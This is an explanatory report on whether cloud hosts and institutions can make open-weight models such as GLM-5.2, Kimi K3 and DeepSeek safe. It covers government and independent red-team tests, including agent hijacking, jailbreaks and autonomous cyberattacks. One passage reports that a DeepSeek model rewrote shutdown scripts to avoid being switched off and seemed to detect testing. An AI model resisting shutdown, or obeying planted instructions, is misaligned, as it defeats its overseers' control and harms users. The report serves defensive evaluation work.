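# Can Cloud Hosts and Institutions Make Other Companies' Open-Weight AI Models Safe to Use?

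## Open-weight models, the organisations that serve them, and what "safe" would mean

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone may download, run and alter. Weights are the numbers in a neural network that are adjusted during training. Language models have from under a billion to nearly three trillion of them (Gillin, 2026, *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*). They hold what the model has learned, such as French grammar and the habit of refusing to explain how to make nerve gas. Many of the best-known open-weight models come from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi), Alibaba (Qwen) and Zhipu (GLM). OpenAI, Google and Meta also publish some. Closed models, such as those behind Claude and most of ChatGPT, stay on computers that the developer controls, and customers send their requests there.

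"Open weight" is a looser standard than "open source". Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable releases and found that none came with the training-data information that the standard definition of open source AI requires. An organisation that downloads a model can therefore change any of its weights, but usually cannot look up what data it was trained on and has to find its faults by testing.

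### How a downloaded model reaches a user

To serve a model, an engineer copies the weights onto machines with enough graphics chips to hold them. A trillion-parameter model takes up about a terabyte of memory at one byte per parameter. Serving software splits the user's text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

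The upstream developer, meaning the company that trained the model, need not be part of this loop. It need not see the question or the answer, and it cannot switch the model off. The downloaded file includes model-level safeguards, meaning refusals and other safe behaviour trained into the weights, but not system-level safeguards, which are protections outside the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) names three system-level safeguards that a developer loses on release: identity checks on users, restrictions on inputs and outputs, and oversight of where the model runs. All three depend on controlling the interface between the user and the model. A company that puts the downloaded model behind its own interface has that control, at least over its own users.

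Such a company is an intermediary, and there are several kinds. One kind, a host, runs the model on its own computers and sells access to it. Together AI, Baseten, Fireworks and Amazon Bedrock do this with Chinese models. In *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick (2026) counted at least 16 providers headquartered outside China that offer DeepSeek's latest model. Nolan (2026), in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, reports that Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google in August 2026 about hosting Kimi K3 for a share of the revenue. Data access was among the unsettled points, so whether a developer gets data from a hosted model depends on the contract as well as the engineering.

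Product companies build more specialised tools on top of open-weight models. Thomson Reuters adapted Alibaba's Qwen for document review that it used to run on Claude, and the legal software firm Harvey trained its Tenet model from Kimi K3. Institutions, meaning hospitals, agencies, schools, banks and firms, offer a model to their staff, clients or the public. Some rent it from a host, and some run a copy on their own servers.

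These roles overlap, and one product can depend on several of them. A law firm that uses Harvey Tenet depends on choices made at Moonshot, at Harvey and at whichever company runs the servers. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came out of a workshop in April 2024, was an early attempt to set out who could do what. It warns that responsibilities can be missed in such a long chain. For example, a hospital might assume that the host filters dangerous requests, while the host assumes that the hospital does.

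### How many businesses use them

The answer depends heavily on whether one counts businesses or tokens.

Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software, tracks what its American customers pay for. Nolan reports that 6.1% of customers that spent anything on AI in July 2026 paid for a model-serving platform, up from 4.5% in January. The August figure, in Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, was 6.4%, or 3.6% of all businesses in the data. Ramp thinks the true share using open models is probably lower, because the same platforms sell access to closed models. But the figure could also be too low, because it misses businesses such as a bank that runs a downloaded model on its own machines, or a firm that buys a product built on Kimi, perhaps without knowing it.

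Open-weight models look far bigger by volume. Gillin writes that their share of token traffic rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026 on Vercel's gateway, which passes software developers' requests on to many models. Databricks, a data company that hosts models for large firms, published a similar index in November based on more than 10,000 organisations. Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise* (2026) reports that the open-weight share in that index rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in early November, after flattening out in the autumn while OpenAI cut its prices. Databricks counts only traffic to models it hosts, so its index doesn't cover the whole market.

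Both pictures can be right. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* found that platform users are a small and unusual group of AI-intensive firms. A few such firms can generate many tokens, and cheap models also attract bulk work.

Download figures overstate how easily open models can be put into daily use. In Mozilla's developer survey, open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, and 26% of respondents named security, privacy or compliance as a challenge. Sellers of closed models tend to include security audits and health-privacy compliance, while adopters of open models must arrange these themselves or find a host that has.

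### Where an intermediary can act

There are eight places to intervene between picking a model and acting on its answer. Interventions at the first two change the model itself, and those at the other six change what surrounds it.

1. Choice of model. An intermediary can test several candidates and reject the ones that fail, which is usually cheaper than repairing one. Government testers have published results for some of the leading candidates.

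2. The weights. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. When an intermediary does it to make the model safer or less biased, it is safety retuning. But the technique cuts both ways: Partnership on AI notes that fine-tuning can leave a model safer or less safe, depending on the intent and the execution.

3. Serving settings. Whoever runs the servers decides how much randomness goes into picking each token, how long an answer may run and how coarsely to round the weights to save memory. Rounding, known as quantisation, produces a slightly different model from the one that the developer tested.

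4. The system prompt. This is a standing instruction that the software places ahead of every conversation ("You assist nurses. Do not recommend doses."). It costs almost nothing and an administrator can rewrite it in a minute. To the model, though, it is just more text, and other text can override it.

5. Input and output filters. A filter may be a list of forbidden terms or a guard model, a separate and usually smaller model that labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. Meta gives one away under the name Llama Guard. The filter sits outside the main model, so a prompt that defeats the model's own refusals does not automatically defeat the filter.

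6. Tools and permissions. An AI agent is a model connected to software that lets it read files, send messages or run code. The intermediary decides which of these it gets, and whether it works inside a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes stay contained. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, the largest library of open models, puts particular weight on this layer in an interview with Hall, in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*.

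7. Monitoring. Logs can reveal a pattern that no single request would, such as one account asking for the parts of a forbidden recipe over a week, and the operator can then suspend the account. A host that promises never to store its customers' prompts gives up much of this.

8. Human review. A doctor signs the letter, or a programmer approves the code. Review catches errors that no filter recognises, for as long as the reviewer has the time and the knowledge to disagree.

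No single intermediary controls all eight unless it runs everything itself. A host that sells only access to a model controls the servers, the logs and any filters it adds, but it rarely knows whether a question about opioid doses comes from a nurse or a teenager. A hospital that rents the model does know this, and it writes the system prompt and grants the permissions, but it may not know how coarsely the host has rounded the weights.

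### Four kinds of harm

If a hospital gives its staff an assistant built on an open-weight model, at least four things could go wrong, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

A hospital employee might ask the model how to forge a prescription. If it refuses, the employee can try a jailbreak, a prompt written to make a model answer what it was trained to refuse. Filters and monitoring are the natural defence against this kind of misuse by an institution's own users. The hospital is better placed than most to deal with it because, unlike a host that sells to anyone with a credit card, it knows its users by name and can discipline them. In either case, a determined person can download the same model at home, so the safeguards can limit misuse only on the service itself.

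Attacks through outside content don't require a malicious user. Suppose a referral letter contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward the patient's records to an outside address. If the assistant obeys, this is agent hijacking, in which instructions hidden in an email, file or web page make an agent act against its user. Checking the user's identity doesn't help, but limiting the assistant's permissions does, since an assistant without access to email cannot leak anything by email. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Hall that much of the danger lies in the software around a model, which is the part an intermediary builds.

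A model can also produce faulty output that nobody asked for, such as a wrong dose, a summary that takes women's pain less seriously than men's, or computer code with a security hole. A filter for dangerous topics will miss these faults, because a wrong dose looks just like a right one. The remedies are choosing or retuning the model and having a competent person check its work. Some faults appear only when a particular word or context, called a trigger, changes the model's behaviour, so ordinary testing will miss them unless it happens to include the trigger.

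Last, somebody with no connection to the hospital may download the same model, remove its refusals and use it for fraud, hacking or worse. No intermediary can stop the misuse of copies run elsewhere. Anyone who has the weights can copy, change and host them out of the developer's sight, which *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) treats as irreversible. The hospital's host is no more able to intervene than the developer. Such a person can easily switch off external safety tools. Trained-in refusals last somewhat longer, but enough fine-tuning removes them from any model, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), and people have already published thousands of text models tuned for that purpose. A library such as Hugging Face can delete a modified version from its own catalogue, but not the copies people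 have already downloaded.

This matters more as the models get stronger. When OpenAI tested its open-weight gpt-oss-120b before release in August 2025, the model came within 1.2 percentage points of the company's best closed model on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The developer can act on that risk before release, for instance by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. After release, governments and anyone working on defences can still act on it, but a hospital can't reduce it with a system prompt.

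### What "reliably" should mean

An intermediary can do something about the other three harms. Whether it can do so reliably is harder to establish, and a successful demonstration is not enough. A useful standard is a measured failure rate that is low enough for the job and stays that low under attack, after updates and in the institution's own setting. Each condition rules out claims that would otherwise sound reassuring.

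Measuring a failure rate requires a large enough test. If a hospital tries 300 prompts and sees no failures, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, because the usual upper limit at 95% confidence is three divided by the number of trials. At 10,000 requests a day, that would allow up to a hundred failures daily. Whether a rate is low enough depends on the consequences, since a hospital could tolerate a hundred clumsy sentences a day but not a hundred wrong doses. The institution also has to count refusals of legitimate work, because a system that refused everything would have a failure rate of zero. When an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face during a test in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face's investigators first tried commercial American models, which refused to analyse some of the malicious code.

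Safety under attack is usually measured by the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that produce the forbidden result. But attackers can try again, so the rate means little unless the number of attempts is given. In November 2025 Yoshua Bengio's expert panel reported in the *International AI Safety Report* that sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If each attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in ten would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^10, which equals one half when *p* is about 6.7%. A safeguard that stops 93% of single attempts would therefore fail about half the time against someone who tries ten times. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from the ones that fail.

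Open weights give a hospital more control over updates. The file on its disk changes only if the hospital changes it, whereas the seller of a closed model can alter the service overnight. But hosts still change their serving software and how they round the model's numbers, administrators edit prompts, and attackers invent new jailbreaks. Institutions are also constantly tempted to swap models. By early November, Databricks was tracking GLM 5.2, 5.3 and 5.3 Flash as separate models in use. Any of these changes can invalidate earlier tests. If someone discovers a fault in the original weights, the developer cannot recall them, so the hospital has to hear about the problem and fix it.

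The institution's own setting matters because most published tests use general questions, often in English, and test the model without any surrounding tools or software. A hospital in Lisbon that uses an agent with access to patient files to summarise discharge notes in Portuguese is running a setup that nobody else has tested.

### The dispute of July 2026

In the summer of 2026, people began to argue publicly about whether outsiders can make an open-weight model safe. Kimi K3 had come close to matching the best American models at a fraction of the price, and US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. The technology industry responded on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August.

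Much of the letter is about cost, competition and freedom from a single supplier. On safety, it argues that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, while open ones let a broad community "examine their behavior, identify vulnerabilities, develop safeguards, and improve them over time." It adds that defenders against AI-assisted hackers need models as good as the attackers'. It also concedes that developers cannot control weights once they are released, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

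Anthropic did not sign the letter. Its chief executive replied on 27 July, in *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026), that open models potentially carry a higher risk than closed ones because it is very difficult to apply guardrails to them or monitor their use, and nobody can withdraw them. He opposed a ban on business use because the people he worries about, who would use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. In the same post, Anthropic disputes the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

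Both sides have money at stake. The signatories include Amazon, Baseten, Fireworks AI, Together AI and Databricks, which all make money by hosting open models. Anthropic sells closed models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that critics, including White House adviser David Sacks, accused Anthropic of protecting its business when it refused to sign.

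The two sides are largely talking about different harms. The letter's point about safeguards is strongest for an organisation protecting its own users, which can inspect, retune, filter and confine the model to reduce misuse by staff, attacks through outside content, and faults. Amodei is mostly concerned with copies run elsewhere, and the remark about guardrails and monitoring is plainly right for those. It would be too strong if applied to a host's own service, since a host can put a filter in front of Kimi K3 and log the traffic much as Anthropic does with Claude, although how well such a filter works is a separate question. Amodei also mentions serious alignment problems, meaning that a model may pursue ends its makers did not intend. An intermediary that takes on the weights also takes on any such problems, as faults in the model.

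The letter and Amodei do disagree about whether wide access favours attack or defence. The letter uses the example of cybersecurity, where a defender with a good model can find and patch holes. Amodei's example is biology, where a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while the defence would take years even in the best case. This disagreement is again about copies run elsewhere, so a host's filters cannot resolve it.

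The letter's position on testing is closer to Amodei's than the quarrel suggested. The letter calls for rigorous evaluation instead of assuming that closed systems are safer, and Amodei wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Mozilla noted that by September, Washington had debated a ban and decided against it.

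## Government tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 as a host would receive them

A host that downloads an open-weight model gets no protection except the refusals that the developer trained into it. To measure how well those refusals work, testers have to run the weights without added safeguards and attack the model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US Department of Commerce, did this in the summer of 2026 with GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) had released on 16 June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes it as probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025, and rates its safeguards and security as mixed.

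The testers set up the model much as a host would. They downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, loaded them onto their own cloud servers, used Z.ai's recommended settings and added no filters. They also left the model's trained-in refusals in place. Anyone who has the weights can remove those refusals, so CAISI calls its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. That caveat matters most for copies run outside the host's control. A nurse using a hospital's assistant can only send it prompts, so prompt-based attacks are the right test of the risk from a host's own users.

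### Hijacking an office assistant

CAISI built a private test called HijackEval to measure agent hijacking. The model works as an office assistant, with tools for handling invented emails, calendar entries and documents. The testers plant hostile instructions in that material and check whether the model carries out the attacker's task, partly or fully.

The first round used 31 attacks that anyone can find online. The testers paired four attacker tasks with three routes in (email, calendar and document), for twelve combinations. For each combination, they picked the attack that worked best against that model on a practice set of scenarios, then measured its success on a fresh set. This imitates an attacker who rehearses, and the fresh set keeps a fluke in practice from inflating the score. No attack succeeded against GLM-5.2.

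In the second round, an automated system searched for attacks tailored to each model, trying one candidate at a time. The testers ran the search five times per model, on a single task and route. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more candidates than the other open-weight models before an attack succeeded, but fewer than the American closed models. So its clean score in the first round does not prove it is immune. However, one task and one route may not represent the rest.

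### Requests for help with cyberattacks and biology

CAISI next tested how GLM-5.2 responds to malicious users. It wrote 30 requests for help with offensive hacking, each plainly stating a malicious or unauthorised purpose. It sent each request once as written and once wrapped in whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on GLM-5.2. The model refused most requests both with and without the jailbreak, which tended to make its answers less detailed. But the sample is small. By the rule of three from the previous section, even refusing all 30 requests would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 10%.

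By contrast, GLM-5.2 never refused when the testers gave it ten tasks to carry out instead of questions to answer. The tasks came from ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University that uses real past flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model gets a vulnerable version of that software and the patch that fixed the flaw, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can, meaning code that turns the flaw into control over the program. The testers counted how many messages the model would complete, up to 300, before it refused or a filter blocked it.

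CAISI concludes that the model's safeguards do not fully prevent help with attacks when nobody states a malicious purpose. Such requests are hard for a host to filter, because a company's security team may do exactly the same work to check its own defences. A filter that looks for malicious wording would miss the same requests the model does, while one that blocks all exploit development would also block security teams. Knowing who the customer is would help more than either filter. In a test of how much help the model can give, it earned 21.4% of the available marks on all 41 ExploitBench flaws, compared with 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40.7% for GPT-5.5, both with their filters off.

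GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones, and its answers were more detailed than the American models'. The testers graded whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether the answer was correct, so an equally detailed wrong answer would score the same as a correct one. The result shows that a host can't rely on GLM-5.2 to refuse sensitive biology questions, but it doesn't show how much the answers would help an attacker.

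### What the gap with American models measures

In the security and safeguard tests, CAISI ran the American models as the public gets them, with their developers' system-level safeguards on, including any filters the developers use for particular subjects. It chose to run GLM-5.2 without system-level safeguards, to match what someone would have after downloading the weights and running them without additions.

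This is the right comparison for a buyer choosing between Claude and a bare copy of GLM-5.2. It is less useful for judging the weights themselves, because the published results don't separate the effect of training from the effect of the filters that Anthropic and OpenAI run around their models. A host could in principle supply such filters itself, but to close the part of the gap that comes from training, it would have to retrain the model or choose a different one. To separate the two effects, the testers would have had to repeat the biology questions with Anthropic's and OpenAI's filters off, or with a filter added to GLM-5.2.

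The government assessment compares GLM-5.2 with unfiltered American models on ability and with filtered ones on safety. Both choices make sense, but the public can't get an American model that has both the ability of the unfiltered version and the safety of the filtered one. A filter that blocks exploit development also makes the product worse at it, and a host that adds one to GLM-5.2 should expect the same loss of ability.

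### Kimi K3, tested before its release

The tests of Kimi K3 are weaker evidence about what a host receives than the tests of GLM-5.2, because the testers worked on the model before its weights could be downloaded. Moonshot AI opened Kimi K3 to customers on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute published a joint preliminary assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), on 23 July. They do not say how they ran the model, only that its hosting arrangements limited them to a selection of cyber tests.

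No safeguard stopped Kimi K3 from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations during the government tests. The testers gave no refusal rates for written requests and did not report on hijacking or biology.

UK AISI and CAISI did measure how well Kimi K3 could carry out cyberattacks when it attempted them. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, but it did not achieve the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, in any of the 41 tasks. The most capable models achieved it in 20 tasks on average. UK AISI and CAISI also tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the leading American models reached step 28.5.

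Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of its success rate (the 95% range runs from under 1% to about 45%), and the network was an easy target, with no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The agencies still conclude that the model can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. A host that sells unrestricted access to Kimi K3 is also selling that ability, but each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, which would show up in the customer's usage records.

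Moonshot later published Kimi K3's weights under its own licence. According to TechInformed, businesses above a certain size that sell access to the model need a separate agreement with Moonshot, while purely internal use is exempt. Moonshot therefore has some say over large commercial hosts, but not over a hospital that runs the model only for its staff. TechInformed mentions no safety conditions in the agreement.

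### DeepSeek's models under attack

CAISI's earlier results for DeepSeek were much worse than those for GLM-5.2. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, covered three DeepSeek models, of which R1-0528 was the most secure. Agents built on it were on average 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were processing. Under a common jailbreak, it answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. The announcement also quoted the commerce secretary calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted", so the agency did not publish in a neutral setting. The assessment of GLM-5.2 contains no such statement and credits the model where it did well. The models and tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but resistance to hijacking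 no longer looks exclusive to closed models.

In May 2026, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro's resistance to jailbreaks for FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation (*Security Stress Test*, 2026). The model refused every direct request for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. They then used three kinds of jailbreak, and between 98% and 100% of attempts succeeded in each subject. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

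An institution that tried only direct requests would have recorded a perfect score. The researchers estimated that the three attacks took 15, 45 and 150 minutes of work. The quickest was a published jailbreak for an older DeepSeek model, which worked every time without changes. The other two required control over parts of the request that an ordinary chat user can't edit, so a hospital that offers only a chat window would have blocked them. The published jailbreak needed only the user's own message.

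Struppek and colleagues ran all their tests through DeepSeek's own service, so they tested whatever DeepSeek was serving at the time rather than a downloaded copy. There is little reason to expect the bare weights to do better. The researchers point out that DeepSeek cannot patch copies people have already downloaded. However, a jailbreak that circulates as one fixed text is about the easiest kind for a host's filter to recognise.

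DeepSeek has since made the model substantially safer, according to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). DeepSeek paid for the assessment, but Concordia, a Beijing-based safety organisation, designed and ran the tests, and DeepSeek had no veto over the findings. Jailbreaks that adapted to the model's replies still cut the August version's safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, and it broke safety rules much more often without a host's filters than with them. In unfiltered tests, it also rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of relevant cases to avoid being switched off. Concordia advises caution about that figure because the model often showed signs of detecting that it was being tested.

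### Why the same weights can behave differently at two hosts

CAISI warns that its results might not hold for Z.ai's own service or for other companies that host the model, especially on security and safeguards. One reason is quantisation, the rounding of weights to save memory. GLM-5.2 comes in 16-bit and 8-bit versions, and CAISI tested the 8-bit one because Z.ai appears to serve that version to its customers. Sixteen bits can encode 65,536 different values and eight bits only 256, so the conversion rounds most weights to a nearby value. These small errors pass through every layer of the network and slightly change the probability of each next token.

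Rounding errors should affect refusals least when the model firmly refuses a request and most when the request is borderline, which is where jailbreaks are meant to push it. In a simplified case, the model chooses between a word that begins a refusal and a word that begins an answer, and the refusal's score is higher by *s*. The probability of refusing is then 1/(1 + e^−*s*). If *s* is 5, the model refuses 99.3% of the time, and a rounding error that lowers *s* by 0.1 makes almost no difference. If *s* is 0, it refuses half the time, and the same error lowers that to 47.5%.

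CAISI checked that the 8-bit version could match Z.ai's published scores on a science test and a mathematics test. The check was sensible, but such tests contain no requests that a model would refuse, so a host whose copy passes still doesn't know whether the model's refusals have changed.

Another source of variation is the prompt template, the fixed text and markers that serving software puts around a conversation so that the model can tell the operator's instructions from the user's words and its own earlier replies. The model learned to refuse within one particular format, so a host that gets the format slightly wrong, or adds its own system prompt, gives the model input that differs slightly from its training. Even a short prompt can affect results. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower when the testers left out a short prompt from Z.ai that asks for an explanation, an answer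 and a confidence score.

Hosts also differ in what they let through. Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) found an example by accident, when Moonshot's service blocked three test prompts before they reached the model. Ubicloud, itself a host, commissioned the study from a firm called Superagent.sh. The authors had help from Claude Opus 4.8, which was also their baseline for comparison.

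Government testers ran two rounds of tests on each model. The first used public benchmarks for refusals, jailbreaks, hijacking, protection of confidential data and faithfulness to source documents. In the second, an AI agent running on GLM-5.2 devised attacks, learned from those that failed and tried again. It tried about a dozen ideas per model in each area. The testers counted a model's failure only if it happened again on a second run and survived a review for false alarms. Higher scores indicate safer behavior.

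| Model | Public benchmarks (0–100) | Adaptive attacks (0–100) | Confirmed failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95.0 | 90.0 | 6 of 60 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 93.8 | 58.1 | 27 of 64 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 93.6 | 50.2 | 31 of 63 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.9 | 35.3 | 40 of 63 |

Two of the three open models nearly matched Claude on the public benchmarks, but all three fell far behind it under adaptive attack. The agent chose different attacks for each model and the samples are small, so the second column gives a rough comparison and does not reliably rank the models. The results in the first column also depend on which questions were asked. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused only 70.5% of a public set of 400 harmful requests, although it had refused every direct request from Struppek and colleagues two months earlier. Both teams used DeepSeek's own service, so a difference between hosts cannot explain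 the gap.

The study has the same imbalance as the government tests, since Claude came with Anthropic's filters and the open models came with few or none. Ubicloud attributes most of the gap to those filters, but admits that this is an interpretation the study didn't test. The explanation is plausible, because in an earlier Anthropic test that Ubicloud cites, filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It is also convenient for a host, which can add filters much more easily than it can retrain a model. The study recommends filters built for each model.

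Many models write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. In several cases, a model refused in its visible answer while the trace contained the forbidden material or a secret the model had been instructed to protect. Whoever builds the service decides whether users see the trace, so two hosts could run identical DeepSeek weights and have quite different leak rates because one of them hides or filters it.

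It is unclear how large such differences are in practice, because CAISI used only its own servers and Ubicloud tested each model at a single provider. Until someone sends the same questions to several hosts of one model, a hospital that rents GLM-5.2 can't assume that the government's results apply to its own supplier.

### DeepSeek's rule for releasing weights

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of a policy that treats its own hosted service and the downloadable weights as different products. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that each requires its own approval, so a model that DeepSeek clears for its website does not automatically qualify for open release. *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), describes separate risk assessments for the two channels. DeepSeek also commits to testing every model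 meant for open release with its service-level protections off. CAISI also tested GLM-5.2 without such protections, which is how a host receives a model.

The tests cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. In each area, DeepSeek compares the new model with the best existing ones. If the new model is weaker than the strongest open-weight model, DeepSeek can release it after ordinary checks. If it matches or beats that model but falls short of the leading closed ones, stricter conditions apply. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) lists these as an analysis of how close the model comes to defined red lines, safeguards that preferably still work after release, consideration of a staged release, and approval by an internal ethics committee. If the model matches the leading closed ones, DeepSeek will not release the weights unless the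 analysis shows a documented margin of safety.

Under the policy, DeepSeek promises a summary of test results with each release, including outside tests, which could give hosts better information. But DeepSeek might keep its strongest models on its own service, leaving other hosts with older or less capable ones.

The lowest threshold has a weakness because it depends on what competitors do. If another company releases a more dangerous open model, DeepSeek's next model can be more dangerous too and still pass with ordinary checks. ChinaTechNews adds that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and does not commit to publishing its full safety-margin analyses for the strongest models.

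It is also unclear whether the policy is still in force. On 4 December, 观察者网 reported that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website. It gave no reason for the removal and relied on copies that social media users had saved. A day later, ChinaTechNews described the policy as if it were in force.

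## Microsoft and Perplexity retrain DeepSeek-R1

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 without retraining it. A host can also retrain a model before serving it, as Microsoft and Perplexity did with DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025. DeepSeek had released R1 that January under a licence that lets anyone alter it. R1 is a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, and it writes a reasoning trace before it answers. It avoided subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive.

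Both companies started from the same model, and Microsoft later ran the same tests on the original and both retrained versions, so readers can compare what each retraining changed.

### From Azure to the Senate

Microsoft added R1 to the catalogue of its Azure cloud on 29 January 2025. In the announcement, *DeepSeek R1 is now available on Azure AI Foundry and GitHub* (2025), Microsoft wrote that R1 had undergone "rigorous red teaming and safety evaluations". Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Microsoft also provided a content filter that was on by default, though customers could switch it off. Microsoft gave no test results and did not mention changing the weights.

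Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, released its own version on 18 February and called it R1 1776, after the year of American independence. According to eWeek, Perplexity's engineers wrote that they could not use R1's reasoning without first dealing with its bias and censorship. The censorship could also affect business questions. Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* gives the example of asking what would happen to Nvidia's share price if China invaded Taiwan.

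Microsoft followed on 17 April with MAI-DS-R1, which GitHub (2025) described as a refined R1 that provides access to previously restricted information. Like Perplexity, Microsoft wanted the model to answer the political questions that R1 blocked, but it also wanted the model to refuse harmful requests more often.

Three weeks later, on 8 May, Microsoft's president Brad Smith testified before the Senate Commerce Committee. Senator Jacky Rosen, who had introduced a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices, asked him how to approach AI models from adversarial countries. According to the transcript, Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), Smith said Microsoft did not let its employees use DeepSeek's app because of data going back to China and content that people would associate with Chinese propaganda. But because DeepSeek's model was open, he said, Microsoft could analyse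 and change it "to remove the harmful side effects".

Only one of Smith's two concerns required retraining. Hosting R1 on Microsoft's own servers addresses his concern about data, but the slant in R1's answers comes from its weights, so it remains wherever the model is hosted.

Smith did not say which version he meant. MAI-DS-R1 fits his description best, since Microsoft had built it for this purpose and just released it. But Azure also offered the ordinary R1, for which Microsoft had announced only testing and filters. A senator could easily have concluded that Microsoft had repaired every copy of DeepSeek it served. Gülen (2025) reported in *Brad Smith testifies Microsoft blocked DeepSeek app for employees* that Microsoft had not disclosed details of the modifications.

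If Smith did mean MAI-DS-R1, Microsoft has published a fair amount about it. The model card, *MAI-DS-R1*, gives the size and subject of the training data, the model that wrote the answers, and the test results. It does not explain how Microsoft chose which answers to train on, or give settings such as the number of passes through the data. The card describes about 460,000 training examples for this text-only model, but a data summary last updated on 10 December 2025 lists the amount of text training data as "not applicable" (Microsoft, 2025).

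### How safety retuning works

Engineers start by choosing prompts that bring out the behaviour they want to change. Perplexity identified about 300 topics that R1 censored and collected about 40,000 user prompts in several languages, according to *R1 1776* from There's AI For That. Microsoft used about 110,000 prompts from the safety part of Tulu 3, a public collection of training examples, and about 350,000 multilingual prompts it had developed itself on topics where people had reported bias.

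The engineers then need a target answer for each prompt. For a question about the Tiananmen Square massacre, the target is a factual account, and for a request for help building a bomb, it is a refusal. A reasoning model also needs an example of the reasoning that leads to each answer, because training on answers alone could teach it to stop reasoning. People could write these targets, but paying them to do so for 460,000 prompts would be expensive, so a model usually writes them.

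Next comes supervised training, in which the software adjusts the weights to make the target answers more probable. Microsoft does not publish the exact loss it used, but the standard one, for a prompt *x* and a target answer made of *T* tokens, is

*L*(θ) = −(1/*T*) × the sum, from *t* = 1 to *T*, of log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁; θ)

Here θ denotes the model's weights, *y*ₜ is the *t*-th token of the target, and *p* is the probability the model assigns to that token given the prompt and the earlier target tokens. Suppose R1 nearly always begins a refusal when someone asks about Tiananmen, and assigns a 2% probability to the first token of the factual account. That token adds −log 0.02, or about 3.9, to the sum. If training raises the probability to 90%, the token adds only about 0.1.

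The software calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this over many batches of examples. The loss measures how closely the model imitates the targets and includes no term for safety or truth, so the result depends on the quality of the targets.

Finally, the engineers test the model before and after training. They check both the behaviour they meant to change and the model's mathematics, coding and general knowledge, because the model uses the same weights for every subject and training on one can damage its performance on another.

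### What R1's own answers carry over

Microsoft had R1 write the reasoning and the answers for both sets of prompts. R1's own sentences already have a fairly high probability under its weights, so training on them should change the weights less than training on another model's style would, which helps preserve R1's abilities.

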